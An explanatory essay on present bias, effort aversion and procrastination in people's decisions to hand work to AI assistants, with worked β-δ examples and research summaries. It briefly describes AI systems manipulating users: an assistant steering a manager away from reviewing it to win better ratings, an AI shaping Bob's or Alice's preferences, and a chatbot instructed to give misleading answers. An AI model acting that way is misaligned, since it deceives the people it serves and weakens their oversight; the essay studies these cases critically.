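# Present bias, weakness of will and short horizons in decisions to delegate to AI

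## Faithful AI and people whose plans and choices disagree

A manager has an AI assistant that proposes decisions for her department, such as which supplier to pay first, how to answer a complaint and whom to interview. On Sunday she plans to review every proposal before it takes effect. On Monday morning her inbox is full and she tells the assistant to decide alone, and on Tuesday she does the same. The assistant does what she asks. Most of its decisions are fine, but a few later waste her time and money. The next Sunday, she again thinks that reviewing every proposal is the right policy.

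Handing a decision to an AI can save people and firms effort now but have drawbacks later. Behavioural economists have long studied similar choices in saving, diet and exercise, where what people do can differ from what they planned. For AI, the question is whether people systematically delegate more than they would endorse over a longer term, even when the AI faithfully does what they tell it. The answer could well be no. Much delegation is sensible, some people delegate too little, and a manager who stops reviewing her assistant's work may have found that the assistant is reliable.

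### Principals, handovers and faithful AI

The manager is the assistant's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it follows. AI developers use the word in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes principals from people whose interests the AI only has to take into account, such as the other party in a negotiation. An AI can have several principals at once, such as a business that deploys it and an employee who uses it.

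A handover is a principal's choice to let an AI make a decision that the principal used to make. A manager who reads an AI's proposal before deciding is only taking advice, but she hands over the decision if she lets the proposal take effect unread. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats a handover as an ordinary choice under uncertainty, in which the principal considers whether she would do better by delegating, given her beliefs about the agent. People often delegate to imperfect agents, and the paper gives the example of a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. But to be willing to delegate every possible decision, the principal must totally trust the agent's beliefs, even when it shares her values, and this is a very strong condition. A rational principal will therefore usually hand over some decisions and keep others, so a handover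 alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

A faithful AI, which alignment researchers also call intent-aligned, tries to do what its principal intends. It can still misread an instruction or lack a relevant fact. An assistant with goals of its own is not faithful. For example, it might talk the manager out of reviewing because she gives it better ratings when she feels relaxed. Assuming that the AI is faithful sets aside the dangers that come from such goals and leaves those that come from the principal.

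"What she intends" is ambiguous here, because on Sunday the manager intends to review Tuesday's decisions and on Tuesday she intends not to. Both instructions are clear, and neither rests on a factual mistake. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

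To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, so that a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change over time. Each way of evaluating outcomes has its own best policy for the AI. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under all the evaluations the person might come to hold. Somebody then has to decide which evaluation counts, and the mathematics may not settle this. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy content. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome.

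So telling an assistant to be faithful doesn't settle whether it should follow the manager's wish on Sunday or her wish on Tuesday. Waiting for her review would go against what she wants on Tuesday, but skipping it would undo the plan she made on Sunday.

### How a plan reverses

Economists call the manager's pattern time inconsistency. In the lecture *Now or Later?*, Crawford (2014) describes a consistent person as one whose ranking of plans does not change over time unless they get new information. If the manager reads proposals for a month, finds no errors and stops, she has new information. A perfectly consistent planner could have planned beforehand to "review until a month passes without an error".

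The standard economic model rules out time inconsistency. It discounts the value of an outcome by the same factor, δ, for each period of delay, so the trade-off between two dates depends only on the gap between them. Someone who prefers 10 units of well-being now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. Many people do not choose that way. Crawford reports a 1999 experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman in which people picked films from a list that ranged from *Four Weddings and a Funeral* to *Schindler's List*. For the same evening, 66% chose something lowbrow, compared with 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that.

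The usual model of such choices adds one parameter. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces it to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997):

U = u(now) + β × Σ δ^k u(k periods ahead), summing over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here u is well-being in a given period and δ is ordinary patience, as before. The new parameter, β, measures present bias, the extra weight on costs and benefits that fall now. The formula reduces to the standard model when β = 1. If β is below 1, everything in the future loses the same extra fraction of its value, whether it is a day or a year away. Crawford suggests that β = 2/3 is plausible for one day.

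Suppose the manager has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. A review takes 5 units of effort today and brings 6 units of benefit tomorrow, because she catches errors before they do damage.

- On the day, the review is worth −5 + 0.7 × 6 = −5 + 4.2 = −0.8, so she skips it.
- Planned a week ahead, the same review is worth 0.7 × (6 − 5) = +0.7, so she puts it in her plan.

The review is the same in both lines. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β discounts them equally and the choice depends only on the difference between them. On the day, the effort counts in full, but β still discounts the benefit.

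The same arithmetic shows which reviews she would plan and then skip. She plans any review whose benefit exceeds its cost, but carries it out only if β times the benefit exceeds the cost. With a cost of 5 and β = 0.7, she plans and then skips reviews with benefits between 5 and about 7.1. She would carry out a review with a benefit of 8, since its value to her that morning is −5 + 5.6 = +0.6, and would not plan one with a benefit of 4. With present bias of this size, she would still check the decisions that look plainly dangerous but skip the moderately useful checks.

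The result is also rather sensitive to the numbers. She would do the review if it took 4 units of effort instead of 5, and a manager with β above 5/6 would do it even at 5. The numbers illustrate a mechanism, and whether real people have a β of about 0.7 for the effort of checking an AI is an empirical question. Whether she foresees her own lapses is a separate question. Economists call people who do "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive".

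### What she would endorse

To say that the manager delegates too much, we have to compare her with the endorsed level of delegation. This is the amount a person would choose in advance or approve on later reflection, rather than the amount they choose on the spot. At least three standards fit this definition.

One is the choice she makes in advance. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, whose work Sarver's lecture presents, judge a person's welfare by long-run utility, which is benefit minus cost with β left out. By that measure, each skipped review loses the manager 6 − 5 = 1 unit. The model also gives a reason to side with the plan, because on Monday morning she thinks Monday's review is not worth doing but still values every later one at +0.7. She opposes any given review only on the morning it is due, though that is also when she has to do the work.

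Crawford shows how economists divide over this, using a study in which 13 long-term heroin addicts put a price on an extra dose of a drug that reduces craving. They would pay $75 for same-day delivery when asked shortly before their scheduled dose, but $35 for delivery five days later when asked just after a dose. According to Crawford, most behavioural economists take $35 as the true value because the addicts chose it calmly and in advance. Some libertarian behavioural economists object to overruling the person in the moment, and economists outside the behavioural school would mostly refuse to say which price is the true value. Crawford also makes the fair point that economists were the ones who got to define "bias".

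Another standard is approval in retrospect. Crawford notes that people's judgments of their past decisions often agree with their long-run preferences, but the two can differ, because someone who looks back no longer bears the effort and may still be living with the result. On Wednesday the manager, busy repairing Tuesday's mistake, may wish she had done a review that would have taken effort worth 5 and brought a benefit of only 4. Judgments in retrospect can also be wrong in the other direction. In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and with the assistant, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

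The third standard is informed reflection, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Anthropic's document adopts it for dependence on Claude, where acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Reliance is harmless if someone who asks for a piece of code doesn't want to learn to write it, but not necessarily if she has said she wants to improve. The standard works well when a person lacks information, but less well when her considered values change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a person's informed preferences can change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, and that anyone who tries to average them over the stages of a life has to decide how much weight to give each stage.

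The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the manager. She might plan to review every decision, be happy a year later to have reviewed none, and conclude after seeing the error records that she should have checked one in ten. A finding that people delegate more than they endorse therefore depends on which standard the researcher used.

All of this is also hard to measure because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six cases twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to an identical case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some participants seemed to have changed how they decided, while for others the variation looked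 random.

Handing a decision over one day and keeping it the next could be noise of that kind. Present bias predicts that reversals tend towards less effort now. The film experiment shows such a pattern, and a study of delegation would have to show it too before anyone could call the reversals a bias.

### Gradual disempowerment

The manager's lapses matter mostly to her and her firm, but if a recent hypothesis about AI is right, many choices like hers could together matter to society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over society through many incremental transfers of tasks and decisions to AI, without a sudden leap in capability or AI systems plotting to seize power. The paper came out in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared at a machine learning conference the same year.

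Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large social systems serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to run. They think the second reason is easy to overlook. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Ideas spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI takes over the work, these systems need people less, and people also become less able to steer them, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has little force. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens.

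They trace this through the economy, culture and the state, and argue that losses in one area spread to the others, for instance when firms that have grown rich on AI use the money to shape regulation. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks, while in the extreme one they can no longer secure basic necessities. The case rests on incentives and historical parallels. The paper also lists quantities that would help test it, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

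On this account, faithful AI does not remove the worry, because society can drift away from human interests even while each system correctly pursues the goals its users gave it (others dispute how much faithful AI would help). Individuals and institutions drive this drift by following their local incentives, and some principal chooses to make each transfer of a decision to AI.

The right remedy depends on why people choose to hand over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues mainly blame competition, because a company that insists on human review loses ground to one that does not. A principal in that position may fully endorse her handover, given what her rivals are doing. More self-control would not change her decision; only coordination among the rivals would. Present bias would be an additional cause, leading people to hand over more than they endorse even when they have no rivals. A remedy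 that helped one manager keep to her plan would then work without anyone else's agreement. How much each cause contributes is unknown.

Not every handover leads towards disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, says that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, and that the harm depends on effects such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really the person's own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that handovers that are each reasonable could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, but notes that humans routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the rules. For disempowerment to be permanent, they would also have to lose every realistic way of regaining their influence.

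Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could begin. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people for it, so training declines before the automation is complete. The manager can go back to reviewing on any Monday, provided she still knows how to judge a proposal and her firm has not already given the time to something else.

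## Avoiding mental effort as a reason to delegate

When the manager tells her assistant to decide alone, she gets immediate relief from reading proposals, comparing suppliers and working out what an angry customer wants. The worked example valued this relief at an illustrative 5 units. Psychologists have measured how much people give up to avoid mental effort and, more recently, how readily they let a chatbot think for them. The amounts are often large, but they don't by themselves show that anyone delegates more than they would endorse.

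### What people give up to avoid thinking

Psychologists have long assumed that people and animals choose the easier of two routes to the same reward, but most of the evidence concerned physical effort. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested whether this holds for mental effort, using a "demand selection task". In the first experiment, 43 people each drew 500 cards, choosing between two decks on a screen each time. Each card showed a digit. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so people had to switch rules much more often when they used the second deck. Nobody told them this. On average they drew from the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 preferred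 it.

Participants had no reason to choose the easier deck to get home early, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did. They were not just avoiding mistakes either, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 participants who never noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

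In three further experiments, one with subtraction problems instead of cards, people chose the easier option 61–73% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a rate of 65% among about 800 people. The preference depends on the task. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* reports 87% when the harder option was to judge quantities. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were fairly indifferent when the two options were close in difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one.

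Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured in dollars how much an easier task is worth to people, which counting draws from a deck can't show. Their method is called cognitive effort discounting. Participants watched a stream of letters and indicated whether each one matched the letter N places earlier. This is easy when N is 1, but when N is 4 they have to hold four letters in mind and keep updating them. After practising every level, they chose between repeating a hard level for $2.00 and repeating the easiest one for less, starting at $1.00. The offer for the easy level rose each time they chose the hard one and fell each time they chose the easy one. Each change was half the size of the last, so after six choices the offer was close to the amount at which the person found both options equally attractive.

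The average young adult found $0.98 for the easiest level as good as $2.00 for the level with N = 4, giving up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Older adults, whose average age was 75, gave up $1.60. Fear of failing is unlikely to explain this, since Westbrook and colleagues had told participants that payment depended on their effort, not their score. Harder levels also remained less attractive after the researchers allowed for worse performance.

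Some people took the easy level for almost any pay, while others always took the hard one. Those who gave up less money to avoid the hard level tended to score higher on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought, though this explained only about 10% of the variation between people. The easy level never paid more than $2.00, so Westbrook and colleagues could not detect anyone who would have accepted less money for a harder task. Such people may well exist, since *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* found that people who enjoy thinking lean towards the harder levels.

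An AI can spare people much more effort than the easier deck, which still required them to think about every card. It can also spare them the work of making up their minds, and McGuire and Botvinick (2010) note in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs* that people tend to avoid demanding ways of making decisions. But all of these experiments recorded choices about work that was about to start. None asked people to choose for next week as well, so the experiments can't separate a stable dislike of effort from present bias.

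### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

People might avoid effort without disliking how it feels, for instance to save their energy for something else. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) therefore looks at feelings instead of choices. It pools 170 studies with 4,670 participants and 358 tasks, which ranged from virtual-reality games to surgery on real patients. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate, among other things, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. For each extra point of effort that people reported on a task, they reported 0.85 points more frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Of the 15 features of the tasks and participants tested for an effect on this link, including education, feedback and control over the work, only the continent made a clear difference. The link was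 weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America.

David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. In a peer-reviewed reply, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid call this conclusion premature. The evidence is limited because the analysis compares average ratings across tasks, and a task that demands effort may frustrate people for some other reason, such as poor equipment. David and colleagues still found a link between effort and frustration after adjusting for ten features of the tasks and participants, but they acknowledge that a correlation can't rule out every common cause. Average frustration was also only about 35 out of 100, so most of these tasks were not very unpleasant overall.

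People also seek out effort, as the millions who play chess do. Psychologists call this the effort paradox. One explanation is that some people have a high need for cognition. Another is learned industriousness, in which people whose effort has often been rewarded come to value effort itself. David and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that players enjoy chess despite the effort. On all three accounts, an AI that played for them would remove the enjoyment along with the effort, so they have little reason to delegate. The temptation to delegate should be strongest for work that people value only for its results, which probably describes most of the manager's inbox.

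### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In a January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied what people do when a chatbot can do their thinking for them. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

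Participants with AI access had an assistant based on GPT-4o next to each question, which they could ask anything or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave randomized which questions it got wrong so that they could measure the effect of a wrong answer across similar people and questions.

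In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had access to an AI assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access got 71.0% right when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where people use the AI for help but keep reasoning for themselves.

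In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. Everyone in both experiments also answered one question without AI, for comparison.

| Condition | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI available | Wrong AI answers followed, when consulted |
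|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The third column combines questions the assistant got right with those it got wrong. For the first experiment, the figure is the simple average of 71.0% and 31.5%.

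The time limit made people less accurate, but they did not consult the assistant more often or follow more of its wrong answers. However, in Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they overrode it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% under time pressure.

Pay and feedback together had a larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. The same participants received both, so we can't tell which one mattered. The money may have made it worth the effort to catch errors they could have caught all along, or the feedback may have taught people who trusted the assistant too much that it was often wrong. The paid group also did much better on the question without AI, which suggests that they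 were trying harder, but feedback on their own mistakes could have had that effect too.

The high rate of following also overstates how much thinking the assistant replaced. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, and participants without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. Many of those who "followed" a wrong answer may already have had it in mind. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

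People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people with a higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test were more likely to correct them. So reluctance to think probably plays some part, but so do people's beliefs about how reliable the AI is.

### Working against the clock

The evidence on time pressure is clearer for longer tasks. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their screens and keystrokes, and a language model turned the recording into a list of steps. For each step done with AI, the model estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved, (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps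 the developer took and m is the estimated number without AI. If a developer took 100 steps for a job estimated to take 150 without AI, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The average score was 0.451 for developers given one hour and 0.308 for those given four (p = 0.018). Developers given one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those given four. Simpler measures, such as the fraction of the final code that came from the AI, did not clearly differ between the two groups. The result is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues ran the comparison to validate their score. They assumed from earlier research that people rely on tools more when time is short, and took the difference as a sign that the score works.

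They also asked each developer ten questions about how the finished program worked. Across all participants, higher offloading scores went with only slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had relied on AI a lot and still understood their programs well. That figure deserves some caution because they picked out this group after seeing the results. Five of the 11 people in the excluded group said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that how much reliance is appropriate depends on the user's goal.

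Delegating more can be sensible when time is short. On a Monday with a full inbox, the manager gives up more by spending an hour on review. She might have planned on Sunday to "review everything unless the inbox is full", in which case skipping reviews on Monday would be part of her plan and not a lapse.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a system that is more reliable than oneself. Their results support this. In the first experiment, people with AI got 51.3% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half of the time. It raised their accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, they would gain from any assistant that was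 right more than 14.3/(25.2 + 14.3), or about 36%, of the time. They would get about 67% of the questions right with an assistant that was right 90% of the time.

The results differ for people who do better alone. In the group with pay and feedback, the assistant raised scores by 16.8 points when it was right and lowered them by 18.7 when it was wrong, so it had to be right more than about 53% of the time to help. An assistant that was wrong half of the time gave this group no benefit on average.

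The same reasoning applies to the manager's reviews. Suppose a mistake does her 60 units of harm and a review always catches it. If the assistant makes a mistake in one proposal out of ten, a review is worth 6 units on average, slightly more than the 5 units of effort it takes. If the error rate falls to one in twenty, a review is worth only 3 units, and she should stop reviewing. To know whether she skips too many reviews, we need to know the error rate, the harm a mistake does and what she believes about both. The participants in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments got no feedback, and their past experience with chatbots may have given them good reason to expect right answers. Hidden instructions also made the assistant in those experiments mislead its users, which a faithful AI would not do. A faithful AI would still make mistakes, and people may miss them for the same reasons, but it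 would presumably make far fewer on questions like these.

If the manager finds reviews tiring, relief from that effort is also a real benefit, even by the standards of her Sunday plan. Suppose her dislike of each review doubles from 5 units to 10. She will delegate more decisions, but if she has no present bias (β = 1), she will plan to delegate exactly the same ones.

Effort aversion makes present bias more harmful. With β = 0.7 and a cost of 5, the manager plans and then skips reviews worth between 5 and about 7.1 units. If effort aversion raises the cost to 10, she does the same with reviews worth between 10 and about 14.3 units, a range twice as wide.

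### Reasons to keep a decision

People also like to be in charge, and several experiments have found that they will give up money for it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and asked them to estimate each person's chance of success. Based on these estimates, people who only wanted to earn as much as possible would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8–15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence does not explain the result, since the calculation uses participants' own estimates.

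Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the same thing in another way. Participants first stated the terms on which they were just willing to pass a decision to someone else. Under those terms, keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a gamble, and participants later priced the two gambles with no decision attached. If being in charge had no value in itself, both gambles should have been worth the same to them. On average, the gamble from delegating was worth about 17% more, so people had been willing to give up that much to decide for themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, found that people delegate too little to maximise their earnings when they face losses as well as gains, and that they seem to know it.

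In the first two of these studies the alternative was another person, so we don't know whether people would pay as much to keep a decision from an AI. The quiz questions also took much less effort than holding four letters in mind. People probably keep decisions that are easy or feel personal, and hand over those that take a lot of thought. If so, a manager could delegate too little in one part of her job and too much in another.

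Some people avoid algorithms even when this costs them money. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the person. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

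Seeing an algorithm make mistakes may account for part of the difference. This explanation would also fit Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people who found out after each question whether they had been right rejected far more of the assistant's wrong answers. Their extra suspicion was justified, but a manager who has once caught an expensive mistake may go on reviewing every proposal long after the error record justifies stopping. If she looked at that record calmly, she would want to delegate more than she does.

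## Present bias: handing over too soon and taking back too late

A manager who hands a decision over to an AI assistant gets relief straight away, but taking it back requires effort before she gains anything. She has to find out what the assistant has been doing, relearn the cases and clear time in her week. Present bias can therefore make her hand the decision over too soon and take it back too late.

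In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin analysed both situations with the β-δ model. In their setup, a person must do something exactly once within a fixed number of weeks, and can only decide each week whether to do it now. People with present bias put off writing a report because the cost is immediate and the reward is delayed. Seeing a film has an immediate reward, so they do it too early, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call "preproperating".

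How badly people do also depends on whether they are naive or sophisticated. A naive person expects to have no present bias in the future, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts her future bias. Two people with the same β can therefore behave very differently.

### Handing over too soon

Suppose the manager will hand one job, answering complaints, to her assistant at some point in the next four weeks. Whenever she does it, she immediately gets relief worth 10 units. The assistant learns from her replies how she likes to handle complaints, but it will still make some mistakes later. The harm from these mistakes is 8 units if she hands over in week 1 and falls by 2 with each week she waits. By long-run utility, which leaves out β, she should wait until week 4.

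With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, her preference changes when week 3 arrives. Handing over that week is worth 10 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 to her. Waiting until week 4 is worth only 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4, because β reduces the relief as well as the cost if she waits.

| Week | Long-run value of handing over | Value of handing over, seen that week | Value of waiting until week 4, seen that week | Value of waiting one week, seen that week |
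|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.4 | – | – |

If the manager is naive, she waits in weeks 1 and 2 because she believes she will hold out until week 4. In week 3 she gives in and gets a long-run value of 6 instead of 8.

If she is sophisticated, she knows from the start that she would give in when week 3 came. In week 2, she would therefore choose between 5.2 now and 4.8 from waiting a week, and would hand over. Since she knows this too, her choice in week 1 is between 3.6 now and 3.2 from waiting. Knowing that she would give in later removes her reason to hold out, so she hands over immediately and gets a long-run value of only 2.

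O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a coupon for one of four films, which are shown on successive Saturdays and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer. With β = 1/2, the naive person sees the third film and the sophisticated person sees the first and worst. They also prove that when rewards are immediate, even a tiny present bias can leave a sophisticated person much worse off, because many small concessions add up. A tiny bias does a naive person little harm, because she makes only one bad decision.

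This result can reverse if people can do something more than once. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is again 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated person goes in the first week. With two coupons, she skips the first film, because she then has one coupon for each remaining week and can't use either too early. The naive person sees the first two films and misses the best one. A manager who decides every morning whether to review may be closer to this case than to the single handover. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that knowing about one's self-control problems helps more often than it hurts.

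### Taking back too late

Suppose the manager now realises that handing over the complaints was a mistake. Taking the job back would require 10 units of effort from her, and each week of delay does her 1.5 units of harm through poor replies and lost customers. She still has β = 0.8 and δ = 1.

If she acts today, the effort counts in full, as 10. If she waits a week, the effort and the week's loss add up to 11.5, but both lie in the future, so they count as only 0.8 × 11.5 = 9.2. A naive manager waits and expects to act next week. When next week comes, the comparison is the same and she waits again. After a year she still hasn't taken the job back, and she has lost 52 × 1.5 = 78 units to avoid an effort of 10.

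A sophisticated manager knows that she may be tempted again. Waiting two weeks looks to her like 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, which is worse than acting today, so she tolerates a delay of one week but not two. She can therefore wait if she expects to act next week, but she acts now if she expects to put it off again. Either way, she loses at most 1.5 units.

Most people are probably somewhere in between, so O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, add a partially naive person, who knows that she will have some present bias but underestimates it. Suppose the manager thinks her future β will be 0.9. She then expects to compare 10 with 0.9 × 11.5 = 10.35 next week, and to act. So she waits this week, and every week after that. In this example, the same happens whenever she believes her future β is above about 0.87, even if that belief is roughly right.

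O'Donoghue and Rabin say that people can wait forever in their model because the model is simple. In reality, deadlines intervene, and people may notice that they have broken the same promise to themselves many times. But O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson to the next task.

The cost of taking a job back can also rise over time, for instance if the manager forgets how she used to handle difficult customers, and this makes the delay harder to end. If taking the complaints back cost only 5 units, waiting a week would seem to cost her 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2 units, so even a naive manager would act today. Once the cost is above 6 units, she waits. She might therefore correct a bad handover in its first month but not after a year, although it does the same harm each week.

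An increase that she foresees also gives her a reason to hurry. With β = 0.8, she acts on it only if the weekly loss and the weekly increase in cost together exceed a quarter of the current cost. Suppose the cost starts at 10 and rises by 0.5 a week. The naive manager still waits, because she values the cost of waiting a week at 0.8 × (10.5 + 1.5) = 9.6, less than the 10 she would bear now. After a year the cost has reached 36, and the loss and the increase together would have to exceed 9 a week to make her act, compared with 2.5 at the start.

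O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with much steeper increases. A person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films are again worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β = 1/2, the naive person puts off the report until the last Saturday and misses the best film. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, and someone without present bias writes it on the first.

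Sophisticated people can also overcorrect. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that someone who would do best to use an addictive product in moderation may avoid it entirely because she knows she would lose control. Similarly, a manager who knows she is slow to take jobs back may refuse to hand over a job that she would be better off delegating for a few months, and so delegate less than she would without present bias.

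### How a better option can lead to no action

The manager may also have several ways to fix a bad handover. *Choice and Procrastination* shows that adding a better option can make a person do nothing. People choose a task by its long-run value, but whether they do it today depends mostly on how the immediate effort compares with the loss from a short delay.

Suppose that, instead of taking the complaints back, the manager could have the assistant send her only the angriest ones. Setting this up takes 2 units of effort and reduces the weekly loss from 1.5 to 0.5. If this were her only option, she would do it today. If she waited a week, the effort would count for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units in her present view and the additional loss for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a total of 2.4 compared with 2 for acting now.

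Once she can also take the whole job back, the quick fix looks like a poor substitute, because it would still leave her with 26 units of losses over a year. She plans to take the job back but, as before, prefers to start next week. She doesn't use the quick fix in the meantime, because spending 2 units of effort today to save 1 unit next week seems pointless if she is about to take the job back. After a year she has lost 78 units. With only the quick fix available, she would have lost 28, including the 2 units of effort.

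O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a fully sophisticated person never falls into this trap, but that anyone else would fall into it if given a certain additional option. They also show that people can procrastinate more on more important goals, because they make more ambitious plans for them. In their example, a person has $10,000 of retirement savings in an account that pays 1% interest. She could easily move it to one that pays 6%, but she leaves it for years because she keeps planning to search for one that pays 6.2%.

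### How strong present bias is for effort

These examples depend heavily on β. The naive manager in the take-back example waits forever if β is below 10/11.5, or about 0.87, and acts immediately if it is higher.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. On the day, participants tended to move work to the later date. The estimated β was about 0.89 for effort and about 0.97 for money.

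*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of about 0.83. Their predictions suggested that they were aware of at most 24% of their present bias. A person with that level of awareness would expect her future β to be about 0.96.

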